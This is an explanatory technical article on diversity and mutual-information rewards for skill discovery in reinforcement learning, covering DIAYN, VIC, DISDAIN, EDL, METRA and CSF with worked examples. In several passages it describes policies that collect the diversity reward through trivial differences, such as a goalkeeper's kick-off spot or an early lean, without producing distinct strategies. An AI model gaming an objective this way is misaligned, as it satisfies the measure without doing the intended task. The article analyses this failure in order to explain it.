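# Diversity and mutual-information rewards for strategy-conditioned policies

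## Strategy codes and how distinct behaviour is measured

Diversity rewards are added to the training objective in reinforcement learning to encourage a program to behave in several different ways, on top of the usual reward for doing a task well. The program acts in a game or simulated world and collects a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program's policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each available action a in the current situation, or state, s. One full run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurred.

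Ordinary training produces one way of playing. Researchers often want several, for example so that a football team can attack on either wing, a player can train with varied practice partners, or a robot has a second route when something blocks the first. A simple way to get them is to give a single policy an extra input, a strategy code z, so that the policy becomes π(a|s,z). The training program draws a code at the start of each match and keeps it until the end. *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) trained a team this way for battles in the video game StarCraft II. Every unit received the same code, so the units could commit to one joint plan for a whole battle even though each chose its actions from its own partial view.

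### Why training can leave the code unused

The task reward alone does not require the policy's behaviour to depend on the code z. Suppose the football team wins 60% of its matches when it attacks on the left and 50% when it attacks on the right. The average task reward over all codes is then highest when every code produces a left-sided attack, and a policy whose behaviour does not depend on z can reach that maximum. If the win rates were equal, every assignment of sides to codes would score the same, including the one where all codes attack on the left. Because all the codes run through one network, an update that improves play under one code will also tend to shift play under the others in the same direction.

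*InfoRL* (2019) says that a policy function "can just ignore" the code. Mahajan and colleagues likewise warned that all codes "could collapse to the same joint behaviour". Both statements are given as reasons for a design rather than as measured results.

In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to imitate varied demonstrations and then fine-tuned them on task reward. One task, Avoid, had 24 distinguishable solutions, and the imitating policy could perform 20 of them reliably (at least 80% success). After fine-tuning with four standard methods, between one and about six of the 24 remained, while overall success was 98–100%. The researchers suspect that some solutions were shorter and that training drifted towards those. The robots worked alone and took random noise as the extra input instead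 of a fixed code, so the result is evidence that task reward destroys variety, but only indirect evidence that a team would ignore its code.

### Entropy and mutual information

To reward a code for having an effect, one needs a number for the effect. The usual number comes from information theory and starts with entropy, the spread of a probability distribution. For a code with probabilities p(z),

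H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two equally likely codes have an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats, and N equally likely codes have log N, the most that N codes can have. Now let an observer watch some part of the behaviour, O. The conditional entropy H(Z|O) is the uncertainty about the code that remains afterwards, on average, and mutual information is the reduction:

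I(Z;O) = H(Z) − H(Z|O).

The mutual information between the code and the behaviour is zero when the policy's behaviour does not depend on the code, and it equals the code's entropy, H(Z), when the code can always be identified from the behaviour.

Take two equally likely codes. Under the first, the team attacks on the left in 80% of matches, under the second in 20%, and otherwise on the right. O is the side of the attack. Before the match a spectator's uncertainty about the code is 0.693 nats. An attack on the left makes the first code 80% likely and the second 20%, which leaves −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.500 nats. An attack on the right leaves the same amount with the codes swapped. So

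I(Z;O) = 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats.

The figure of 0.193 nats is small, even though any regular supporter would notice the difference. *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) converts such figures into an effective number of skills by raising e to the figure. The two codes here amount to e^0.193, or about 1.2 strategies. A split of 99% against 1% would give 0.637 nats, or 1.9 strategies.

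### From a classifier to a reward

The calculation needs p(z|o), the true probability of each code given the behaviour. In the football example that takes one line of arithmetic. In a game with millions of states nobody can compute it, so researchers train a classifier, the discriminator q(z|o), on matches whose codes they know. Replacing p with q cannot inflate the result. To see why, write the mutual information as H(Z) + E[log p(z|o)], where E is the average over codes and the behaviour they produce, then add and subtract log q(z|o):

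I(Z;O) = H(Z) + E[log q(z|o)] + E[log p(z|o) − log q(z|o)].

The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p agree. Dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(Z;O) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|o)].

Because H(Z) is the average of −log p(z), the right-hand side is the average of

r = log q(z|o) − log p(z),

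and a reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise r like any other reward. Training alternates between two jobs. The team plays a match under a random code and collects r, and then the discriminator trains on that match to predict the code better. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, used this reward with no task reward at all (their method is DIAYN), and eight years later *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces skill discovery with the same bound.

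With N equally likely codes, r is zero when the discriminator gives every code the same probability, log N when it is certain and right, and negative when it gives the true code a probability below 1/N. In the football example, a perfect discriminator gives a reward of 0.470 for a match that fits its code and −0.916 for one that does not, and the average is again 0.193. If the discriminator were overconfident and assigned a probability of 95% where 80% is correct, the average would drop to 0.053 even though the team plays the same way.

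A low reward can come from codes that produce similar behaviour or from a poor discriminator, and the reward doesn't show which. Strouse and colleagues trace a bias against exploration to this ambiguity. When a policy reaches a state for the first time, the discriminator has no training data there and predicts the code badly, so the policy receives less reward. To counter this, they train several discriminators and add a bonus where the discriminators disagree.

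Most uses for teams add r to the task reward with a weight λ:

total reward = task reward + λ (log q(z|o) − log p(z)).

The weight λ sets how much a nat of mutual information counts relative to a win. In the earlier example, the team wins 60% of matches when it attacks on the left and 50% on the right. Assume that a win gives a reward of 1, that r is given once per match, and that the discriminator is perfect. If both codes attack on the left, the team averages 0.60 and gets no diversity reward. If each code takes its own side, the team averages 0.55 plus 0.693λ, which is higher only when λ exceeds 0.05/0.693, or about 0.072. Below that value the best policy still ignores its code, and above it the team wins five fewer matches per hundred. A partial mixture never beats the better of these two extremes, because mutual information is convex in the codes' behaviour.

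Real training is more complicated, but Longhini and colleagues report both kinds of loss. With a reward of this form, their robots kept between seven and ten of the 24 solutions in Avoid, with 94–100% success. In a simulated kitchen, where the robot had to finish three subtasks in any order, the reward raised the number of reliable orders from one to about two of 24, but success fell from 99% to 82%.

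### What the observer gets to see

The football team can collect the diversity reward more easily if both codes attack on the left and the goalkeeper stands on a different spot at kick-off for each code. If O includes the goalkeeper's position, the discriminator identifies the code every time, and the team earns the full 0.693 nats while still winning 60%. This satisfies the objective without producing two styles of attack.

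Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledged that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines a robot that could earn information-based reward by writing random symbols in a notebook. Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, attributes the problem to the features that the objective measures, because badly chosen features lead to trivially diverse skills.

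The designer therefore specifies what counts as distinct behaviour mostly through the choice of O. If O is the action, two codes count as different even if they only make a robot arm bend its joints differently while the hand traces the same path. Longhini and colleagues prefer states for this reason, and Eysenbach and colleagues give the similar example of gripping a cup with different amounts of force without moving it.

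Measuring behaviour by individual states also misses some differences. If two guards circle a building in opposite directions, they stand on the same squares equally often, so a discriminator needs to see the whole trajectory, rather than one position at a time, to separate them. Strouse and colleagues describe an older method, variational intrinsic control, that uses only the first and last states and so distinguishes destinations but not routes. If O is just the final result, the measure cannot distinguish a team that wins on the left from one that wins equally often on the right.

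Anything an observer computes from a trajectory contains at most the information in the trajectory, so a narrower O can only discard differences. Discarding them is often deliberate. A coach who cares about the side of attack should show the discriminator only that, which works if the coach knows in advance what matters.

Many systems give the reward r at every state, so it accumulates over a match. If each of 100 states is enough to identify which of two codes is in force, the total is 69.3 nats, although the whole match can reveal at most 0.693 nats about the code. A λ chosen for one reward per match is then far too large.

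Lintunen tested how much the choice of similarity measure affects the skills a policy learns. In a simple two-dimensional box with no task reward, eight skills trained using the angle between their average positions spread out in different directions around the centre. With another measure and otherwise the same training scheme, the skills differed in how widely they roamed. Lintunen did not test whether either set of skills was useful for a later task.

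### The same quantity for a population

Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also start from the behaviour and write I(Z;O) = H(O) − H(O|Z). With N equally likely codes, H(O) is the entropy of the average of the N behaviour distributions, and H(O|Z) is the average of their separate entropies. The difference between the two is the definition of the Jensen–Shannon divergence with equal weights:

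JSD(p₁, …, p_N) = H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ).

In the football example, the average of 80/20 and 20/80 is 50/50, which has entropy 0.693. Each code alone has entropy 0.500, so the divergence is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193 nats, as before.

The index i can be a code, or it can number the members of a population of separate policies that researchers train together or in sequence. A method such as TrajeDi, which rewards a population for differences between whole trajectories, therefore measures the same kind of quantity as a discriminator that guesses codes. A discriminator learns to estimate this quantity from examples, while a population method can estimate it using the probabilities that its policies assign to their own actions.

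Both are bounded because the divergence cannot exceed log N, which it reaches as soon as the behaviours stop overlapping. Two distinct goalkeeper positions therefore earn the same 0.693 nats (log 2) as two completely different game plans. Beyond that point the reward gives no incentive to move further apart, and *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) connects this with the "static" skills that such methods often find, which cover little of the state space.

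### Partners who have never met

Much of the work on populations concerns cooperation, where a team needs a shared convention, meaning one of several workable but incompatible ways to coordinate. For example, two cooks in a narrow corridor can both keep left or both keep right, but they will collide if they follow different rules. J(π₁, π₂) is the average task reward when policies π₁ and π₂ play together. Self-play pairs a policy with a copy of itself and scores J(π, π), while cross-play pairs policies from separate training runs. Policies from two runs that learned different corridor rules can each score perfectly in self-play and fail completely in cross-play.

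Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner without further training. A common approach is to build a varied population of policies, then train a best response to it, which is a policy that scores as well as possible on average with the population's members. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) follows this approach, training a new policy with a frozen pool of partners. The hope is that an unknown partner will resemble a member of the pool, so the members must differ in ways that matter to a partner, not just in details such as where a goalkeeper stands.

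Two games are the usual tests. One is Hanabi, a card game in which two to five players see everyone's cards except their own and work together to build five coloured stacks, each in order from one to five. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of tokens to tell a teammate which of their cards have a given colour or number. Good teams give these hints extra meanings, such as "this card is safe to play now", which a player from outside the team will not know.

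In the simplified version of Overcooked that researchers use, two cooks work in a cramped kitchen. They carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. They share a reward for every soup served before time runs out. Because space is tight, they have to settle who does which job and who gives way.

People can also play Overcooked, so researchers can test a policy with partners they didn't train. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested a cooperator with human partners. The cooperator's input includes an estimate of its partner's strategy, which it updates during play. The paper reports better overall results than earlier methods with new partners whose strategies lie in a space similar to the one seen in training.

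## DIAYN: skills learned from a discriminator alone

DIAYN trains a policy only on the discriminator's reward, so its results show what that reward produces without a task reward. The method grew out of *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), which proposed counting the different outcomes a program can reliably bring about from its current state. For example, if one code always leads to state A and two other codes always lead to state B, the program has three codes but only two outcomes.

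VIC's discriminator guesses the code from the final state, and the policy receives the reward log q − log p once, at the end of each attempt. VIC can also learn the code probabilities p(z), drawing a code more often after it earns a high reward. Gregor and colleagues tried the method on a grid where a disturbance pushed the agent in a random direction after 20% of its steps. With 30 codes, the policy learned to walk to a different small area for each code.

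Eysenbach and colleagues made three changes to VIC, which they think help explain why DIAYN works on simulated robots as well as on grids. They keep all codes equally likely throughout training. They show the discriminator every state, so the policy receives a reward at each step. They also add a bonus for acting randomly. The first change was not entirely new, because Gregor and colleagues mention fixed probabilities in their VIC paper and used them in their grid experiment. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) also notes that VIC's experiments kept the probabilities fixed.

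### The objective

Write S for the state, A for the action and Z for the code. DIAYN sets out to maximise

F = I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S).

The first term, I(S;Z), is high when the code determines which states the policy visits. The second, H[A|S], is high when the skills taken together use a wide range of actions in each state. The third, I(A;Z|S), measures how much the action reveals about the code to someone who already knows the state. Subtracting it penalises codes that differ only in their actions, for example in how hard the policy grips the same cup.

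Two of these terms are differences of entropies:

I(S;Z) = H[Z] − H[Z|S],
I(A;Z|S) = H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z].

When these are substituted into F, H[A|S] appears once with each sign and cancels, which leaves

F = H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z].

With N equally likely codes, H[Z] is fixed at log N. The term −H[Z|S] is highest when the code can be inferred from the state with certainty, and the discriminator gives a lower bound on this term, as in the previous section. The last term is the entropy of the actions within a single skill, so each skill should act as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable.

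Eysenbach and colleagues maximise that last term with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that already adds action entropy to its reward. They multiply the entropy by a weight α and found that α = 0.1 worked well. Their training objective is therefore a reweighted version of F in which the information term has ten times the weight of the entropy.

### The training loop

One round of training with 50 codes goes as follows.

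1. The program draws a code at random and keeps it for the whole episode, which lasts at most 1,000 steps.
2. The policy receives the current state with the code attached and picks an action.
3. The simulator returns the next state, and the discriminator assigns a probability to each of the 50 codes from that state alone.
4. The policy receives log q(z|s) − log(1/50). This is zero if the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 2%, 1.61 if it gives 10%, and 3.91 if it is certain and right.
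5. Soft actor-critic updates the policy to collect more of this reward plus the entropy bonus, and the discriminator trains on the same states to predict the code better.

At first the discriminator can do little better than chance. But if the robot drifts left slightly more often under code 7, the discriminator starts to associate the left with code 7, and drifting left under that code then increases the reward. Small accidental differences grow in this way. The policy and the discriminator both do better when the codes are easy to tell apart, so training is not adversarial. Eysenbach and colleagues report that changing the random seed made little difference to the skills.

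The constant −log p(z) affects what the policy learns when episodes can end early, even though the policy has no influence over it. Because log q is never positive, without the constant every extra step would lower the total reward, and the policy would do best by ending the episode as early as possible. With the constant, and a discriminator that does better than chance, longer episodes earn more reward. If a robot's episode ends when it falls over, some of the balance in its learned skills may therefore come from the reward for lasting longer rather than from the pressure to be different.

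### What the skills looked like

Eysenbach and colleagues worked out by hand the skills that the objective favours for two codes on a square grid. One skill wanders evenly over the top half and the other over the bottom half. Every square then identifies the code, so the information term reaches its maximum of log 2. The skills lose a little action entropy along the border, where a random step could land in the other skill's half. On an N×N grid the loss is (log 4)/(2N), or about 0.07 nats for N = 10. Because this loss occurs only at the border, the objective favours divisions with short borders, for example at a doorway.

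The paper calls the even split the unique optimum, but its proof does not establish this. The split is one of many optima for the information term, and it is close to optimal once the entropy term is included. Two skills that each stay on a single square, with the two squares adjacent, also earn the full log 2, and only the entropy term rewards them for moving around.

The main experiments used three standard simulated robots: the half-cheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane), the one-legged hopper and the four-legged ant. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

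Eysenbach and colleagues also scored the skills with each robot's usual task reward, which the policy had never received. Some hopper skills stood or hopped for a whole episode and scored at least 1,000, while others fell over immediately and scored below 100. Algorithms trained directly on the hopper's task typically reach 1,000 to 3,000. No learned ant skill scored above 1,000, and an untrained policy that does nothing scores close to that because the ant's task reward includes a bonus for surviving. The ant's skills were clearly different from one another, but walking in curves scores poorly on a task that rewards running forwards.

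### The comparison with VIC

To test the effect of fixing the code probabilities p(z), Eysenbach and colleagues trained a version of DIAYN that learns them, labelled VIC. It set p(z) proportional to e^ℓ, where ℓ is the average of log q(z|s) under that code. With two codes whose ℓ values are −0.1 and −2.3, the first is drawn 90% of the time, so the second gets little further training and has little chance to catch up. They call this the Matthew effect, after the observation in sociology that those who already have tend to receive more.

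"Diversity Is All You Need" measures the effective number of skills as e raised to H[Z]. With 50 codes, this number stays at 50 if their probabilities are fixed, but it fell by a factor of about ten on the half-cheetah and two simpler control tasks when the probabilities were learned.

The experiment supports the claim that learning p(z) leaves most codes with too little practice. It is weaker evidence that DIAYN finds more behaviours, because e^H[Z] measures how many codes the program draws, regardless of what they do. For a fixed uniform distribution over 50 codes, it would equal 50 even if every code produced the same movement. The baseline also differed from VIC as Gregor and colleagues ran it on their grid, where the probabilities were uniform and the discriminator received only the final state.

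### Using the skills for a task

An agent learns skills without a task so that it can use them when a task arrives. In one test, Eysenbach and colleagues picked the skill with the highest task reward, copied its policy and value networks, and continued training on the task. On all three robots, this learned faster than starting from random weights, averaged over five runs. The comparison leaves out the steps used to learn the skills, on the assumption that they are negligible or can be shared among many tasks.

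"Diversity Is All You Need" also trains a second policy, a meta-controller, that picks which skill to run next. On the half-cheetah, it chose a new skill every 10 steps and had to clear hurdles 25 cm high, spaced 3 metres apart. On the ant, it chose every 100 steps and had to visit five waypoints at the corners of a 4-metre square in the right order. Each waypoint was worth 1 point, and the ant received no reward in between. The meta-controller beat two standard algorithms that had no skills to choose from and VIME, a method that rewards exploration.

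A further version did better still on the ant task. Its discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass, so behaviour under different codes had to differ in where the ant went rather than in how it held its legs. The researchers chose this O to suit the task.

DIAYN's skills can also be used to imitate a recorded sequence of states. The discriminator identifies the code that most probably produced the recording, and the policy then runs with that code. On the half-cheetah, this reproduced standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand.

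### The ceiling on the reward

DIAYN's reward is at most log N at every state. The robot can reach this limit just by turning at the start of the episode, if each code has its own heading and the robot keeps to it.

Eysenbach and colleagues use the entropy term to address this. A skill that acts randomly will sometimes enter states that belong to another skill, where the discriminator will confuse the two. To avoid this, the skills have to visit states that are far apart.

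Suppose a wheeled robot has two codes and turns to a different heading under each. Its random actions make the heading vary around the chosen value with a standard deviation of 5°. The discriminator's only input is which side of the midpoint between the two headings the robot is facing.

| Angle between the two headings | Share of steps on the correct side | Information about the code per step |
|---|---|---|
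| 10° | 84.1% | 0.256 nats |
| 20° | 97.7% | 0.584 nats |
| 30° | 99.9% | 0.683 nats |
| No overlap at all | 100% | 0.693 nats |

The entropy term pushes the headings apart, from 10° to 30°. After that, the robot can gain at most another 0.010 nats per step, even by driving to opposite ends of the building. A larger α would increase the wobble, and with a wobble of 10° the headings would need to be 60° apart to earn the same 0.683 nats. The entropy term therefore enforces a minimum separation that scales with the policy's randomness, but it doesn't reward distance beyond that. METRA, a later method, rewards distance directly.

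The randomness also has to affect whatever separates the codes. If the robot has an arm, it can steer its wheels precisely and wave the arm at random, earning much of the entropy bonus without making its heading more random.

The paper tested the entropy term on a point moving in a two-dimensional box. With a small α, the skills travelled a long way in different directions but left large areas unvisited. A larger α made them visit more varied states, and a still larger α made them hard to tell apart. In 600 imitation tasks, skills trained with less entropy did only slightly worse. These results suggest that entropy helps each skill cover more of the state space. They don't show that it turns trivial differences into different strategies, because the skills with little entropy were already far apart.

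The half-cheetah learned to run and flip, although leaning slightly to one side might have been enough. One plausible reason is the number of codes. Only 12 headings fit at 30° apart, so 50 codes cannot all rely on the same easy difference. Another is that easy differences are not available everywhere. In one experiment, the program started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. The skills shared the hallway and then spread out in the room, because the later reward made up for the early steps in which the discriminator could not tell them apart. Both explanations suggest using more codes than there are easy ways to differ, but in practice the method often fails to use all the codes it has.

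### Why training stops at the first few differences

In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) calculated the reward assuming that the program estimates every probability perfectly. States that some skill already visits can earn up to log N, while states that no skill has visited earn zero. A policy that already collects a good reward near its starting point therefore has no incentive to explore further. In real training, the bias against unfamiliar states that Strouse and colleagues describe makes this problem worse.

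Their repair, called DISDAIN, is a bonus for disagreement between discriminators. It equals the entropy of the discriminators' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence again, now between discriminators instead of codes. With two discriminators and two codes, if one discriminator assigns 90% to the first code and the other assigns 90% to the second, the average is 50/50 and the bonus is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both assign 50% to each code, their matching predictions indicate that the skills overlap, and the bonus is zero. As training data accumulates, the discriminators' predictions converge and the bonus shrinks.

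Strouse and colleagues tested the DISDAIN bonus in Four Rooms, a grid of 104 squares divided by walls. The program started in one corner and had 128 codes and 20 steps, enough to reach any square but one. Without the bonus, it never exceeded 30 effective skills and barely left the first room, while the best runs with the bonus learned about 90 skills and reached all four rooms. A simple bonus for rarely visited squares worked about as well there, but counting visits is impractical in a game with millions of possible screens. On 57 Atari games, with 64 codes, DISDAIN again increased the number of skills, whereas a popular general-purpose exploration bonus did not help.

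In these experiments the discriminator received only the final state, so a skill in Four Rooms is a square to finish on. Ninety skills therefore give ninety destinations, though a person might count only four different things to do there. The extra skills still helped with reaching goals. When the researchers chose a goal square and gave the policy the skill code that the discriminator associated with it, policies with more skills reached more of the goals.

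Campos and colleagues found the same lack of coverage in two-dimensional mazes. In a maze with narrow passages, most skills went to different parts of the first room, and together they reached no further than an untrained policy moving at random. In a corridor, moving the starting point from the centre to the left produced completely different skills, although every position remained reachable.

Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL) is an alternative that splits the work into three stages. The first collects states from all over the maze. The second trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into one of a limited number of codes and reconstructs the state from that code, so each code comes to represent a region. The third rewards the policy for reaching the region that belongs to its code. By then the reward no longer depends on where the policy has been, so the policy gains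 no advantage by staying close to the start.

EDL's skills spread over all of a simple maze, but the first stage, finding the states, becomes the difficult part. In the maze with narrow passages, the exploration algorithm failed, so Campos and colleagues supplied valid positions from the simulator. They also needed an extra technique to keep the policy from getting stuck behind walls on its way to a region. An advantage of EDL is that a person can decide where the skills should go by choosing which states to collect. In a tree-shaped maze, the researchers provided only states from the right-hand side, and the skills all went there.

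Neither set of experiments fully tests DIAYN. Campos and colleagues set the entropy weight to zero in their closest equivalent, and Strouse and colleagues also left out the entropy bonus. Some randomness in the actions might have helped the skills reach further, but it would not have raised the ceiling of log N.

### Which skills maximise mutual information

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked which skills would maximise I(S;Z) if training worked perfectly and the number of codes were unlimited. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, giving less weight to later steps. With three states, a policy is a point in a triangle. Any mixture of two achievable points is also achievable, and the achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. If a task's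 reward depends only on the state, the expected reward is a weighted sum of these shares. At least one corner is therefore always among the best policies, and each corner is best for some reward.

Write ρ(s|z) for the shares under code z and ρ(s) for their average over the codes. The mutual information is the average distance between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

I(S;Z) = E[ KL( ρ(s|z) ‖ ρ(s) ) ].

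Maximising the mutual information between skills and states gives probability only to policies whose state distributions are farthest from the average. These distributions are all equally far from it and lie at corners of the achievable set, so every skill is the best possible policy for some reward. This is a weak guarantee of usefulness, because the reward could be one that nobody would want. For example, a robot that turns 30° and stays there is optimal for a reward for facing that direction.

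Barring coincidental ties in distance, there are also at most as many distinct skills as states, whereas there can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are at most 10 skills and up to 1,048,576 corners. Extra codes duplicate existing skills. A program that handles a new task by picking its best skill will therefore often have no optimal policy to pick, however many codes it trained with.

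The paper's positive result concerns ρ(s), the state distribution averaged over skills. If the skills maximise mutual information, this average is the best starting point for a program when an opponent chooses the worst possible reward. The program's loss here is the reward it misses plus the divergence between its final state distribution and its starting one. The result assumes that the program can adjust its state distribution directly and exactly, which no practical algorithm does. It also doesn't explain DIAYN's success in fine-tuning, which started from the single best skill rather than the average. The analysis lets the code probabilities vary and leaves out the entropy term, so it describes only part of DIAYN's objective.

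Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, include the entropy term and ask whether distinguishable skills help a program learn about its environment. Their example has two codes, five states and one unknown bit. From the start state, the action READ leads to one of two states depending on the bit, and so reveals it. Two other actions, LABEL 0 and LABEL 1, each lead to a state of their own and reveal nothing. After the first move, no action changes the state.

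One way to maximise the objective is for the policy to take a different LABEL action for each code and then act at random forever, without ever learning the bit. The state then identifies the code perfectly, which earns log 2. The random actions add α times the maximum entropy of log 3, but they change nothing, so they cannot make the skills more distinct.

Other optimal policies do read the bit, but never under both codes. Within one world, READ always leads to the same state, so the discriminator could not tell the codes apart if both used it. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of skills reads the bit in at most half of its runs. Someone guessing the bit from a run's history would be right 50% to 75% of the time, compared with 100% if the program always chose READ.

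The theorem is about exact maximisation in an environment designed for the purpose, and does not predict what DIAYN's training would find there. The conflict does not depend on imperfect training, though. When one action is useful under every code, the objective still favours reserving it for one of them. Adding a third code would not help because, by the same reasoning, each code would have to take a different first action, and the policy would read the bit in only a third of runs.

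## METRA and SIPO: rewarding distance between behaviours

DIAYN's reward stops growing once the discriminator can identify the code, however far apart the behaviours are. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace this to the definition of mutual information, which depends only on probabilities and would stay the same if every distance between states doubled. Their method, metric-aware abstraction, rewards the policy for travelling far in a direction that depends on its code.

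### METRA's objective

Mutual information can be written as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the state–code pairs that occur in training and pairs matched at random. METRA replaces this divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Maximising the exact distance takes a lot of computation, so Park and colleagues simplify it, partly by considering only the final state of an episode.

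In the simplified version, a code z is a direction, for example an arrow of length 1 on a flat surface. A network φ maps every state to a point on the same surface. A step from state s to state s′ earns

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

which is the distance that the step covers in the direction of the arrow. The policy and φ both train to increase this reward. Because φ could inflate it by stretching the whole surface, training also imposes a constraint:

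‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 whenever s and s′ are one step apart.

If the shortest route between two states takes k steps, and each step changes φ by at most 1, the states' φ values are at most k apart. Park and colleagues call k the temporal distance. The rewards in an episode add up to (φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z, because the intermediate terms cancel. The total reward is therefore at most the number of steps on the shortest route from the first state to the final one.

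Suppose a robot has two codes, +1 and −1, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The robot needs 3 steps to lean to one side, and a discriminator recognises the code from the first step. Under DIAYN, leaning and then staying put earns 100 × 0.693 = 69.3 nats, and so does driving away for the whole episode. Under METRA, leaning earns at most 3, driving away can earn 100, and driving 50 steps out and 50 steps back earns nothing in total.

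The constraint also affects what φ learns to represent. A simulated ant can move its legs into a new pose within a few steps, but it needs many steps to cross the floor. The reward is therefore highest when a two-dimensional φ encodes the ant's position on the floor, and Park and colleagues found that φ learned to do this.

LSD (2022), an earlier method by Park and other colleagues, used the same kind of reward but limited φ by the straight-line distance between states instead of the number of steps. The name refers to a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how fast a function's output can change with its input. Straight-line distance makes sense for coordinates but makes little sense for camera images, because the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images is a poor measure of how far the robot has walked.

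### What METRA learned

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. The ant and the half-cheetah received their coordinates and joint angles. A four-legged robot, a humanoid and a kitchen robot received only 64 × 64-pixel camera images. For the walking robots, a colour gradient on the floor made their position visible in these images.

To compare the skill-learning methods, the researchers ran 48 random codes and counted the unit squares of floor the robot entered, or the units of track for the half-cheetah. In the kitchen, they counted how many of six tasks, such as opening the microwave, the robot happened to complete. Over eight training runs per method, METRA had the best coverage in most environments and was the only method that learned to walk in varied directions from images. LSD learned this in the two environments with coordinates but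 failed with images. DIAYN left large parts of the space unexplored.

A second policy that chose a new code every 25 or 50 steps did best or nearly best on five tasks when it used METRA's skills, with four runs each. METRA can also reach a goal without further training by picking the code that points from φ of the current state to φ of the goal, and it did best on all five goal-reaching tasks.

These results are good evidence that METRA's skills take robots further, but weaker evidence of variety in general, because the coverage measure for walking robots counts the ground they cover. An ant that learned ten ways of waving its legs on the spot would cover only one square. The skills learned also depend on the number and kind of codes. With two-dimensional codes the ant ran in every direction, whereas with 16 separate codes the half-cheetah also learned a backflip and a still pose. Park and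 colleagues did not test METRA on games, and the method assumes that the program can observe the whole environment and that the environment's rules stay fixed. A teammate who is also learning would break the second assumption.

### An explanation from mutual information

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.) They analyse the training of φ and the policy separately.

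Write v for the movement φ(s′) − φ(s). A contrastive method, which learns by comparing true pairs with random ones, would train φ to maximise

E[v · z] − E[log E′[exp(v · z′)]],

where z is the code in force, z′ is a random code and E′ averages over random codes. The first term is high when each movement points along its own code. The second penalises movements that also point along other codes. Together they form a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and a step. For small movements, the second term is roughly proportional to the squared length of v, which is what METRA's constraint limits. Training φ under METRA therefore approximates maximising this bound. When Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's training of φ with the contrastive version, the ant covered as much ground as before.

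Zheng and colleagues also argue that METRA enforces its constraint only on average. After 20 million training steps on the ant, the squared length of v averaged 0.988 over 10,000 sampled steps, but it varied between steps, and they conclude that some steps exceed the limit. If so, φ could stretch the three leaning steps in the earlier example and shrink others. However, METRA's algorithm caps the credit for a short step at 0.001, so short steps can do little to offset long ones. They leave this cap out of their analysis because it is small, but a smaller cap makes the constraint stricter.

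METRA, however, rewards the policy with only the first term. With the two codes +1 and −1, a movement of length c in the right direction then earns c. If the second term were included, it would earn c − log cosh c, which is 0.566 for c = 1 and 0.675 for c = 2. The reward would again be limited to log 2, about 0.693, but this time for each step. When Zheng and colleagues included the second term in the policy's reward, the ant failed to discover skills. The limit is probably not the whole reason, since steady movement with c = 1 would still earn 0.566 per step, while standing still would earn nothing.

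Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), trains φ on both terms and the policy on the first. It also learns to predict the total future movement in φ as a vector, from which it can calculate the expected reward for a code. Across six environments, with ten runs each, CSF performed about as well as METRA, better in some tasks and worse in others. Three alternatives to the formula v · z performed very badly.

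The two papers disagree more about explanations than about results. Zheng and colleagues show that φ can be trained without the Wasserstein distance. But one version of their policy reward failed, which supports Park and colleagues' criticism that mutual information alone is a poor reward for exploration.

### What the learned map represents

METRA and CSF both measure distance through φ, so it matters whether φ corresponds to anything real in the environment. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi et al., 2025) gives conditions under which CSF recovers the environment's true variables, up to a linear transformation. In the paper's example, a robot explores a maze with only a camera. Under those conditions, a linear formula could convert φ into the robot's position.

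The proof relies on the formula v · z, which helps explain why Zheng and colleagues' alternatives failed. It also requires diverse skills, meaning that each movement identifies the code that produced it. This requirement is relevant to DIAYN's entropy bonus, because a policy that acts completely at random under every code produces the same movements under all of them and so doesn't have diverse skills.

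The guarantee is limited in two ways. First, it assumes that the skills are already diverse and that φ is optimal, so it doesn't show that training will achieve this. Second, a linear transformation can stretch one variable more than another, so the map could represent both a robot's position and the angle of its arm but give the arm far too much weight in the distance.

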